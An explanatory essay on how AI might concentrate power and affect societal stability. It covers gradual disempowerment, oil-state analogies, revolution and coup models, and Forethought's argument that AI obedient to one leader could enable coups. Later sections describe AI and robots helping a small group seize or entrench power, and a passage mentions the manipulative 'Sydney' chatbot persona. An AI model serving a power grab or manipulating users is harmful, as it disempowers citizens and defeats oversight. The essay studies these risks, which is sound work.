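# Concentration of power and the long-term stability of societies that combine people and AI

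## What concentration of power and long-term stability mean

Power is concentrated when a small group holds so much economic, military, political or ideological power that others can no longer check it. The idea is old, but AI has renewed interest in it because AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through software or machines) can take over work that rulers and owners have always needed people to do. Some writers expect this to leave power with a few states, firms or individuals, and fear that such an order could last for a very long time. Others think some concentration is necessary to keep a dangerous technology under control. Still others think AI will give ordinary people more power, or that it will change less than the other groups expect.

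Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, thought it likely that AI would shift the balance of power in the world, but they could not tell whether the shift would make societies more or less equal, or how long it would last. These questions remain largely open, and few people are working on them. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours said it knew of a few dozen. "Power" and "stability" each have more than one meaning in this debate, so it helps to separate the meanings before weighing the arguments.

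### Where power comes from

In *The Sources of Social Power*, a four-volume history of power, the sociologist Michael Mann defines power as the capacity to make other people do what they otherwise would not. He argues that human societies form around four sources of power, each of which can develop independently of the others.

Ideological power comes from people's need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. A preacher has it if her congregation stops shopping on Sundays because she asked. Economic power comes from organising how people produce, distribute and consume things. A supermarket chain that tells a dairy farmer what it will pay for milk has a lot of it. Military power is organised physical violence, and a soldier at a checkpoint uses it when deciding which lorries may pass. Political power is the regulation of a territory. Most people meet it in routine decisions, such as a planning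 office refusing them permission to build a garage.

Each of these forms of power can turn into another. *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, the sociologist Domhoff's account of Mann's theory, compares power to energy in physics, which changes form and has no primary form. A preacher can win votes for a candidate by naming him from the pulpit. A supermarket chain can get a council to pay for a new road by threatening to move its depot. Soldiers at a checkpoint can start charging a toll, and a planning office can make a landowner rich by allowing two hundred houses on a field. Domhoff's own examples are larger in scale, such as religions that raise armies and armies that conquer states.

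Usually one or two sources of power dominate. Domhoff thinks economic power does in the United States, while Mann insists that no single source can determine the overall shape of a society. If Mann is right, someone who holds only one kind of power will still need people who hold the others. For example, a billionaire needs courts to enforce his contracts, and a general needs someone to pay the troops. The danger is greater when one group holds several sources of power, or has enough of one to gain the rest.

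In *Introduction*, which opens a volume of essays on Mann, Schroeder points out that most social theorists use only three sources of power and that critics have disputed the decision to treat military power as separate from the state. Domhoff gives four historical reasons for the separation. The earliest states had little or no military capability, most later ones did not control every armed force on their own territory, some armies conquered territory without any state directing them, and armies sometimes overthrow the governments they serve. The last reason is the one that matters for AI, since a theory that treats the army as simply part of the state has trouble describing a coup.

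Mann also distinguishes distributive power, which is power over other people, from collective power, which people gain jointly by cooperating. Collective power grew enormously in the twentieth century. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010, and average lifespan doubled. AI could greatly increase collective power, for instance by speeding up medical progress, and still leave most people with less say than before. So evidence that AI makes a society richer doesn't show who controls that society.

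The other distinction, which Schroeder explains, is between despotic power, which a state wields over society, and infrastructural power, its ability to reach into society and get things done there. Pre-modern empires had strong despotic power but little infrastructural power. An emperor could execute a courtier but might have little idea how much a distant village had harvested. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had both kinds. Modern democracies combine weak despotic power with strong infrastructural power, which is why a Danish tax office can know almost everything about a citizen's income and still lose to her in court. A state that used AI agents to read every tax return and permit application would almost certainly gain infrastructural power. Much of the argument about AI and government is about whether its despotic power would also grow.

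### Extreme concentration

Many ordinary situations involve concentrated power, from a company town to a military junta, but the literature on AI mostly concerns something worse. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define it as a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in an order that sustains itself and "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, they treat power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist, which is close to Mann's notion.

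The definition has three parts. First, AI has to be what gives the few actors their power. They might have better models than anyone else, or control the chips and data centres on which the models run. They might also be better placed to benefit from AI that everybody has, as a government with a large security apparatus would be. Such a lead could build up over years, open quickly if AI systems began to improve their own successors, or appear almost overnight if somebody stole the systems or seized control of them.

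The group must then use that power to disempower a majority. Stead and Hobbs list political, economic, military and epistemic ways of doing so, where "epistemic" means control over what people know and believe. These nearly match Mann's four sources. A company with an overwhelming technical lead that still obeyed regulators and paid its taxes would not meet this condition. It is unclear which population the majority refers to. Stead and Hobbs write of global disempowerment, and on that reading an AI-run dictatorship over fifty million people falls short of the definition, even though those people would be disempowered. 80,000 Hours sets a similar threshold, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future, and treats the capture of one government as a step on the way.

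The last part of the definition is entrenchment. Stead and Hobbs point to leaders who no longer need the generals and officials who might desert them, and to values that outlive a person because he built them into AI systems. Both are arguments about lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse. Entrenchment is the hardest part of the definition to apply, because nobody can observe in a regime's first year that it is irreversible. Many rulers who looked permanent have fallen, so calling a regime entrenched is always partly a forecast.

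The forecast also has to account for checks on power beyond elections and courts. Domhoff reports that in some societies before the first states, ordinary members may have restrained would-be rulers with gossip, scorn, shunning and, if necessary, assassination, and people who disliked a leader could join another group. Informal checks still exist. Officials leak, soldiers fire over the heads of a crowd, and skilled workers emigrate. A fully entrenched order would have to survive these checks as well as formal opposition.

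### Two senses of stability

Long-term stability can mean endurance or resilience, which do not always go together. Endurance means that an order persists, whether it is good or bad. Resilience means that a society absorbs shocks and corrects its mistakes without collapse or large-scale violence.

In China, concentrated power did not keep society stable. The Communist Party took power in 1949, and in 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, which forced peasants into communes and moved farm workers into projects such as backyard steelmaking. Under pressure to show success, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took its share of grain based on those reports, and villages starved. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who shared Peng's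 views, after which few officials wanted to report bad news. By most estimates, tens of millions of people died before the leadership retreated from the policy in the early 1960s.

The Party still governs in 2026, and the famine did not seriously threaten its rule, so it has been remarkably successful at enduring. But its failure of resilience from 1959 to 1961 was about as bad as any modern state has produced. Punishing critics partly explains both results, because it protected the leader and also cut him off from the information he needed. One case cannot prove that concentrated power always corrects itself badly, and the Party did eventually change course. Still, it shows that whether a regime will last and whether its society can fix its errors are separate questions that need separate evidence.

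Conversely, a political order can end while its society survives. Portugal's dictatorship had lasted about four decades when young officers overthrew it in April 1974 with very little bloodshed. Portuguese society came through, and the country had a democratic constitution two years later. If we measured stability only by how long a political order lasts, we would have to count this as a failure.

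Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of a totalitarian regime that AI might lock in for an extremely long time. The fear is that such a regime would endure without being resilient.

### People and AI agents in one system

Questions about stability have usually concerned institutions staffed by people. Increasingly they will concern human-AI systems, in which people, organisations and AI systems make decisions and carry them out together. (The research literature uses the older and broader term "socio-technical system".)

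Imagine a benefits office that pays housing support. A claimant uploads her payslips and lease. An AI agent reads them, looks up her tax record, compares the figures with the rules, and drafts a decision and a letter explaining it. An official reads the draft and signs or changes it. If the claimant thinks the decision is wrong, she can appeal to a tribunal. Besides the agent and the official, the system includes the minister who sets the rules, the company that supplies the model, whoever writes the agent's instructions, the tribunal and the claimant.

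Suppose an official has formal authority to decide every case, but she receives forty files a day, each with a draft decision, and has time to read ten. The drafts determine the outcome of the other thirty, even though she signs the decisions.

Suppose the ministry wants to save money and changes one line of the agent's instructions, so that a missing bank statement becomes grounds for refusal. The next morning, every office in the country refuses claims without one. Before the agent, thousands of caseworkers would have had to carry out the same order, and some would have delayed, phoned claimants to ask for the missing statement, or talked to a journalist. The caseworkers were a check on the ministry, though nobody had planned it that way.

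The agents' speed also makes errors faster to fix. If the tribunal finds that the rule is unlawful, the ministry can correct the instruction and rerun every refused file within a day, which the old office could never have done. So the agents might make the office more or less resilient, depending largely on whether anyone around them notices the errors and can have them corrected.

### How power is spread today

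Power is already very unequal, but no single group is close to holding all of it. The United States has the largest economy by nominal GDP. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund projected that it would produce $31.8 trillion of the world's $123.6 trillion in 2026, or about 26% (Voronoi, *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*). That is slightly above the maximum of a quarter that 80,000 Hours gives for any country. But China's economy is larger at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for what money buys in each country (Statistics Times 2026, using the same IMF edition).

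Firms are much smaller. In the figures that 80,000 Hours used in 2025, Walmart had the largest revenue of any company, at $680 billion, or about 0.6% of a world GDP of $110 trillion. A like-for-like share would be lower, because revenue includes the cost of goods bought for resale, while GDP counts only the value that each producer adds.

The best available figure for political power is the number of people living in democracies. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the V-Dem dataset, for which thousands of scholars and country experts rate political institutions. The report counts a country as an electoral democracy if it holds free, fair and recurring elections with universal suffrage, if the winners actually govern, and if parties, media and civil society can operate on a reasonably level field. At the end of 2025, about 2.2 billion people, 26% of the world's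 population, lived in countries that met at least this standard, down from 50% in 2005. Only 0.6 billion of them lived in liberal democracies, which also have effective checks on the executive and a strong rule of law.

Much of that fall depends on how India is classified. The classification that Nord and colleagues use treats India as an autocracy from 2017 onward, according to Our World in Data, which adds that other sources show a decline in Indian democracy but still classify the country as a democracy. Counting its 1.4 billion people as living in a democracy would raise the total to about 3.6 billion. None of these figures measures military or ideological power, for which there is no comparably simple number.

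There are four main views of how AI will affect this distribution. The first is that AI that replaces human labour will strip citizens of the bargaining power they have because rulers need their work, taxes, military service or consent. The second is that a small group could use AI to seize power abruptly, without the many willing soldiers and officials a coup once needed. The third is that some concentration is necessary for safety, since a developer without rivals has less reason to cut corners and dangerous capabilities are easier to guard when few people hold them. The fourth is that competition and cheap access will spread AI's power widely, or that AI probably won't become capable enough to upset the present balance much.

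## The view that people lose bargaining power when AI replaces their labour

A state depends on its people's cooperation. Whatever its legal powers, it stops functioning if enough workers strike, taxpayers refuse to pay and conscripts go home. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this dependence is a large part of why states serve their people at all, and that AI could end it without anyone seizing power. Ministries, firms and armies would adopt AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost or fear of a rival, and might eventually manage without most people.

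### Why states need their people

Kulveit and colleagues think governments and markets broadly give people what they want, though often badly. This is partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking, or choosing what to buy. Governments and markets also depend on human work and judgement, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

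A government that lives on taxes from wages gains when its citizens are skilled and healthy, so it has a reason to pay for schools. If it needs soldiers, it can't treat their families too badly, because the army might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. Individual police officers can refuse orders, and officials such as judges and benefits caseworkers have some discretion over how they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' reliance on their people in these ways pushed states to become more responsive. They also think the need for an educated workforce helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within about two generations.

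AI could take over each of these jobs. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would tax the profits of the firms that ran them. Drones and automated surveillance could do much of the policing and might identify the organisers of a protest before it began. AI could draft laws and decide cases, which would leave fewer people able to soften a harsh rule.

Governments would have good reasons to replace human soldiers and officials with AI. A country that didn't might fall behind one that did, and AI administration could be faster and cheaper. AI officials that reliably followed instructions wouldn't take bribes or build their own factions, which would appeal to both honest reformers and dictators.

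Dean Ball (2026) made much the same argument in September, in the opening post of AI Futures, the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. He works for OpenAI but wrote that the post gave only his own views. Ball argues that political power has always depended on soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers being willing to cooperate. He quotes David Hume's remark that rulers have only opinion to support them, and thinks this may soon stop being true. He worries that people could keep electing representatives and remain formally free under their constitution after they had lost any real influence.

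Ball thinks power can also be spread too thinly, as in a world where any malicious individual could easily harm thousands of people.

Rulers can need people without having to bargain with them, though. North Korea's government needs soldiers, officials and farm workers as much as any other, but North Koreans have almost no say in how it rules. Medieval lords needed peasants and forced them to work. So being needed for their labour isn't enough on its own to give people influence.

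Scarcity may be part of the answer. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) divides economic history by which input was scarce. Land was scarce before the Industrial Revolution. Populations grew until an extra worker produced barely enough to live on, and in purely economic terms a landowner could easily do without that worker. Then technology and machinery grew much faster than the number of workers, and labour became the scarce input. Output in advanced countries has since grown about twentyfold, and pay has risen roughly in step.

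Korinek describes the industrial economy with the formula Y = A·F(K, L), where output Y depends on technology A, capital K and labour L. He then considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, and assumes that robots will soon do any physical work too. The formula becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M stands for machines. Because L and M are added together, a firm can swap one for the other. Wages then can't stay above the cost of having a machine do the same job, and firms can keep building machines. If Korinek is right, people would lose the scarcity that made them valuable to employers and governments.

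### How the losses reinforce one another

A natural reply is that if workers lose their wages, another institution can make up for the loss. For example, the state can tax the companies that own the AI and pay everyone an income.

Kulveit and colleagues think that handing out the profits of AI would make citizens depend on their government, whereas today a government that taxes its citizens depends on them to be productive and cooperative. Suppose a government pays every adult a monthly income out of taxes on AI firms, and then wants to postpone an election. It could stop paying people who objected, and they'd have no work to withhold in return. The payments would protect people from poverty, but they would also give the government leverage that it doesn't have now.

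Firms also use money to gain political influence, as the tobacco industry did for decades. AI companies already have a financial reason to resist some kinds of regulation, and they would have more money to do so if they took over a large part of the economy. Favourable laws would then make them richer.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues point out that ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limited the harm an idea could do to its followers. A group ruined by its own beliefs tended to lose out to others, and its beliefs tended to disappear with it. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and read much of what circulated.

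Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Journalists and users wrote about it, companies trained new models on text that included their writing, and users could later coax models from other companies into similar behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues say that Sydney did little harm, so the example shows one way culture can spread through machines but not that the result is dangerous.

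Each of these links could also work in people's favour. A government that still answered to voters could break up a company that had grown too powerful, and a popular movement could force a government to act. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the links favour neither outcome, but they expect the bad one because firms, ministries and newspapers would all gain by using AI in place of people. It is hard to see which of them would resist long enough to help the others. That seems right if AI is cheaper and better at nearly everything. If it's better at only some things, many institutions would still need people and would have a reason to resist.

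Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence over the economy and the state, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. In the milder case, the economy could grow spectacularly, and people could easily miss that anything had gone wrong.

### Oil states as a precedent

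In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) fear a future in which AI replaces human labour, and they compare it to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its citizens' work. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because they get a financial return. A government that builds schools gains taxpayers, and a software company offers free meals and laundry because it badly needs engineers. An oil state has less reason to build schools because its money comes from oil. Drago and Laine expect labour-replacing AI to weaken the incentive to invest in people in the same way for every government and large company that relies on it.

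*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, mainly argues that society as a whole would have less reason to care about human beings. An added note corrects readers who took the essay as a warning about inequality between people. Inequality could be quite low in a country whose government no longer had any practical use for its citizens.

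The best evidence in the series is a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, which Drago and Laine quote. Both countries had oil and gas income of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

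So oil income doesn't determine how a ruler treats his people. Eibl and Hertog expect an oil-rich elite to keep the money for itself unless the population seriously threatens the elite's survival, in which case it pays for welfare. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, he inherited a rebellion in the south of the country.

Norway did well for another reason, which is that it had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years, with an honest civil service and a critical press, when it found oil in 1969. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen, and the country ranks near the top of the world for human development. Masi and Ricciuti, whose work Drago and Laine also cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

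Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no sign that growing reliance on resources made them more autocratic. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that the harmful effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends more on who controls the income than on how much there is.

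Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse, but doubt that many countries could copy it. They also expect AI to be worse than oil, because people still have to run the wells and guard the pipelines, whereas AI and robots might do even that work. Oil also runs out, so even Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and train its people to work in them.

Norway is also a weaker test than it looks, because the state still needs its citizens. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and much of the rest comes from taxes on what Norwegians earn and spend. Norwegians also staff the ministries and serve as conscripts. Norway therefore shows that a good democracy can survive a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens, but not what would happen if the state didn't need them for anything.

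### When a revolt pays

Eibl and Hertog's explanation of Oman resembles an influential theory of democracy. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites gave ordinary people the vote to prevent revolution. In *Our Argument*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) separate de jure political power, which institutions such as elections assign, from de facto power, which comes from what a group can do to others by force. Before the First Reform Act of 1832, fewer than one in ten British adults could vote, but the rest still had some de facto power because they could riot.

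Acemoglu (2019), in *Institutional Change and Democratization*, a lecture for students at MIT, works through the simplest version of the theory. A small elite receives a share θ (theta) of national income Y, and N citizens divide the rest equally, so each gets (1 − θ)Y/N. If the citizens revolt, they win and take over the whole economy, but the revolt permanently destroys a share μ (mu) of it. From then on each citizen gets (1 − μ)Y/N. Revolt is better for them than putting up with the elite if

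(1 − μ)Y/N > (1 − θ)Y/N, which simplifies to **θ > μ**.

National income cancels out, so whether the country is rich or poor makes no difference. The citizens only have to compare the share the elite takes with the share a revolt would destroy.

The figures below are invented to show how AI could change the comparison. National income is 100 in each row.

| Situation | Elite's share θ | Share destroyed μ | Citizens' income without revolt | Citizens' income after revolt | Does revolt pay? |
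|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.60 | 0.50 | 40 | 50 | Yes |
| Automated work only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 20 | 50 | Yes, by more |
| Automated work and policing | 0.80 | 0.85 | 20 | 15 | No |

The elite has to concede something to citizens in the first row but nothing in the last, where citizens are half as well off as they were at the start.

The middle row doesn't fit well with the view that people lose power when they lose work. In Acemoglu's model, automation that only makes the elite richer makes revolt more attractive. The threat of revolt disappears because automated policing makes revolt too destructive. On this theory, automating the police is much more dangerous to citizens than automating factories.

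The model also explains why an elite that fears revolt might offer the vote instead of money. Citizens can organise only occasionally, which Acemoglu represents by letting μ take its lower value with probability q in any year. In other years a revolt would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one and the elite pays nothing. Acemoglu and Robinson point out in *Theory of Political Transitions* that help given under a temporary threat therefore doesn't guarantee help later.

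Assume that the elite in the first row are a tenth of the population, and that taxation wastes a share of national income equal to half the square of the tax rate, so that a 50% tax wastes an eighth. The citizens would then prefer a tax of about 56%, with the revenue shared equally across the population. This would raise their total income from 40 to about 54, which is more than the 50 they could get from a revolt, so a permanent tax would prevent one.

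But if the threat arises in only one year in five, and people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, payments made only in threatening years are worth about as much to them as a steady income of 44, so they would rather revolt. Giving them the vote solves the problem, because a majority can then keep the tax in place during quiet years.

If AI surveillance made chances to organise rarer without making revolt more destructive, the elite would be under more pressure to share power permanently, because its promises would be worth even less whenever a chance came. To be safe, the elite would need tools that kept μ above θ all the time or prevented people from ever organising.

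Some historical evidence supports the theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. But Acemoglu and Robinson say their account probably fits men's suffrage better than women's suffrage, which they connect with women's entry into the workforce.

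Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu and Robinson infer what a group will do from what would benefit the group. Each person may want the regime to fall but prefer that others take the risk of revolting. Acemoglu's model avoids this problem by assuming that citizens share the gains equally and that every revolt succeeds, and it treats difficulty organising only as a change in μ. If Apolte is right, a big rise in inequality might produce no revolt, and AI's effect on people's ability to organise would matter far more than its effect on their incomes.

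Some evidence about that effect comes from Beraja and colleagues, whom the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho cites. They found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology in response to unrest, and that the purchases reduced it.

### Carvalho's worst case

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, uses that finding in a broader argument about what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to deserve attention. Like Acemoglu and Robinson, he thinks European elites accepted democracy and the welfare state partly because unrest threatened their safety and their factories. AI could remove both worries, because elites would need few workers and automated surveillance would help them deal with protest. Elites would then have little reason to pay for public education, healthcare, or a basic income for people who had lost their jobs.

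Carvalho compares the owners of advanced AI with feudal lords. A feudal lord was brutal by modern standards, but he needed a steward, a butcher, a blacksmith and people to work the land, and he lived among them under customary obligations. The owners of advanced AI might not need anybody nearby. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and cotton and clean its house. The family used to sell cars, employ cooks and gardeners, and pay tax at every step. Now it buys and sells almost nothing, so the state has very little to tax.

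Drago and Laine expect governments to collect enough tax from AI companies that they no longer depend on their citizens. Carvalho thinks governments might instead have to bargain with those companies over taxes, or might run out of money altogether. In his version the state loses power too, and ownership of the AI matters even more. Carvalho doesn't think cheap AI would stop workers from losing bargaining power. If nobody could monopolise the technology, AI companies would have less power over everyone else, but other owners of capital could still stop needing workers.

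He adds that people might become less capable as AI improves. A teenager who hears that an AI model now beats 85% of human programmers has less reason to learn programming than when it beat only half. If many teenagers decide not to learn, the same model will beat a larger share of the next generation without improving. Employers would then have more reason to use it.

Carvalho's scenario requires AI to replace nearly all human work, elites to stop caring about everyone else, and democratic governments to fail to respond while they still can. He gives reasons to think each is possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are to happen together.

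### Would the vote survive?

People may be able to keep their political rights after losing their economic importance. Millions of voters in rich democracies, such as pensioners, neither work nor could fight. Few pensioners could strike, yet governments are so afraid of them that Carvalho thinks abolishing American pensions is politically impossible, despite also thinking they are unsustainable. Women won the vote in many countries without any serious prospect of overthrowing the government by force.

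Both cases are hard to explain if people get only the rights they could seize. Once a right exists, parties compete for the support of the people who hold it, courts enforce it, and most citizens come to think that removing it would be wrong. This remained true in Norway after it grew rich from oil.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote in a society that still runs on other people's work. Human officials count the ballots, and a government that ignored the result would face strikes and soldiers who had voted for the other side. If AI did all of this work, a law protecting the vote would be much harder to enforce. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rights that exist only on paper.

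People might also lose bargaining power less visibly if they keep voting for politicians who rely on AI for advice on what the law is, what it should say and what the budget allows. Voters could still change the government, but the new ministers might depend on the same systems.

I think the evidence favours the defenders of institutions if AI replaces a small share of human labour, and the pessimists if it replaces all of it. Democracies have long protected groups with little economic power, but those groups always had relatives and allies whose work the country needed. No democracy has had to protect a population in which almost everyone had little economic power.

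### Will human work stop mattering?

The argument depends on AI replacing people across most of the economy. If AI mainly makes them more productive, they may gain bargaining power. Even when AI is better at everything, people can find paid work as long as AI capacity is scarce. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour of her time in court is worth more than an hour of typing. But if firms can build cheap machines almost without limit, scarcity no longer protects workers. They could still find work, but their wages might not cover their rent.

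Some people will probably prefer human teachers, nurses or priests at almost any price. Drago and Laine answer that parents who want a human teacher still need someone to pay for the school, and that governments with no use for educated workers might not pay for it. This seems too quick, because a democratic government funds schools partly because voters want them, and parents with savings or other income could pay teachers themselves. But demand for human workers might give most workers a living without giving them much influence. An oil state's engineers earn good salaries, and that hasn't given its other citizens a say in government.

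So far, the evidence shows weaker employment for some young workers but no general collapse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much AI could affect them. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, after controlling for events that affected a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people used AI to automate tasks, and pay changed little.

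In August 2026 the same economists published an update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. They estimated that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

Showing that AI caused the gap is harder than showing that the gap exists. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home, and firms may be reluctant to hire beginners whom nobody will train in person. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, just as technology firms were recovering from a hiring boom. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that their result held when they left out technology firms and jobs that suit remote work. This makes these explanations less convincing, but some combination of them is still possible.

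*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. It found no significant effect of chatbots on either in any occupation, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. The study also measured pay and hours, whereas the American study found its main effect in the number of young people employed. The two results are therefore less contradictory than they appear.

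The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, is a broader measure. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century, whereas Carvalho says it has fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression. They disagree partly because estimates depend on how economists treat the income of the self-employed and which sectors they include. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which leaves out farms and government, put the share at about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. But much of that decline came before ChatGPT's release, and Carvalho attributes the fall to the move of manufacturing to China and the weakening of unions.

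If Kulveit and colleagues are right about how the danger would develop, none of these figures would show it early. In a simplified model they adapt from Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first because people become more valuable in the tasks that machines can't yet do, and collapse only when few such tasks remain. Good wage figures in 2026 are therefore compatible with their forecast, which makes the forecast hard to test before it is too late to do much about the danger.

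The sources of government revenue may be a better indicator, since they show directly how much a state relies on its people. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes watching for countries whose finances begin to resemble those of Norway or Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. In 2022, taxes on companies made up only 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most of the rest came from taxes on what people earn and spend, so these governments still have a strong financial reason to want their citizens in work.

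## The view that a small group could use AI to seize power

Some writers think AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over a state. Citizens could also lose their bargaining power over decades without anyone intending it, but a coup is deliberate and usually over within days. Plotters now depend on other people, because somebody has to drive the tanks and occupy the television station, and most of the army has to stay in its barracks. These writers think AI could free plotters from this dependence.

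### Why coups have needed many people

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups. About half of all coups fail. Singh argues that a coup is less like a battle, which the side with more firepower wins, or an election, which goes to the side that most soldiers prefer, than like a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do.

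*Seizing Power* starts, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, with officers who can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed and who face great danger if they choose the wrong side. So each officer tries to join the side he expects to win, which is the side he expects the others to join.

For example, suppose a battalion commander hears on the radio that a general has seized the capital. The numbers below measure how good each outcome would be for him.

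| | The coup succeeds | The coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | 5 (promotion) | −20 (prison or execution) |
| He stays loyal | −5 (dismissal) | 0 (nothing changes) |

If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining is worth 5p − 20(1 − p) to him and staying loyal is worth −5p. Joining is better for him if 30p > 20, meaning he thinks the coup has more than a two-thirds chance of succeeding.

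Now suppose he hates the general and would be 8 points worse off under his rule. Both numbers in the "succeeds" column fall by 8, because he would have to live under the general whichever side he had chosen. The two 8s cancel out, and he should still join above two-thirds. An army full of officers who dislike a coup can therefore let it succeed if each of them expects the others to give in. (This assumes that one commander's choice barely affects the result, which isn't true of the man whose tanks guard the presidential palace.)

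Plotters and their opponents therefore put a lot of effort into shaping what officers believe about each other. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh borrows from Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. A group has common knowledge when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A national broadcast creates common knowledge in a way that a hundred private phone calls don't.

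One of Singh's cases is the Soviet coup of August 1991. The defence minister, the interior minister, the head of the KGB and other senior officials confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Formally, they commanded almost every armed man in the country. But Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, climbed onto a tank to denounce them, and state television showed this that evening. The troops never stormed his headquarters, and the coup collapsed within three days.

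In *When Coups Win*, the economist Capozza also treats coups as a coordination problem, but among an elite. In his model, weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power give a person influence over the result, and extra people without them add nothing. He explains differently why about half of coups succeed. He argues that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate mostly reflects how much risk they will accept. If he is right, AI that made coups easier might lead to more attempts without changing the share that succeed, so a steady success rate wouldn't show that the danger had stayed the same.

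### AI that obeys one person

The fullest argument that AI could let a small group seize power without other people's help is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* is about future systems that would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. According to the report, published in April 2025, many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems plausible within five or ten years.

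A leader has to earn the loyalty of human officers and can lose it, but he could have an AI workforce built to obey only him. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, because there would be pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in the army. But laws, orders and ethical norms conflict, so somebody has to decide in advance which the AI will put first.

Suppose an army buys armed robots that must follow both the law and the commander-in-chief, and nobody has settled which comes first. A president declares an emergency, postpones an election and orders the robots to clear the parliament building. The supreme court rules that the order is unlawful, and the attorney general replies that the court has no jurisdiction. A human colonel would have to decide for himself whether to obey, and he would worry about what the other colonels were going to do. The robots would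 all apply whatever rule their developers had written, at the same moment.

It's hard to find a good rule for when military AI should refuse orders. Today's systems follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. To prevent coups, Forethought would want autonomous systems that sometimes refuse an order even when a general insists that it is legal. Few generals would want to take such a system to war, and their reluctance is reasonable, because a robot that wrongly refuses a lawful order could lose a battle. Forethought thinks that leaders who want obedient systems could easily win this argument, particularly in a crisis.

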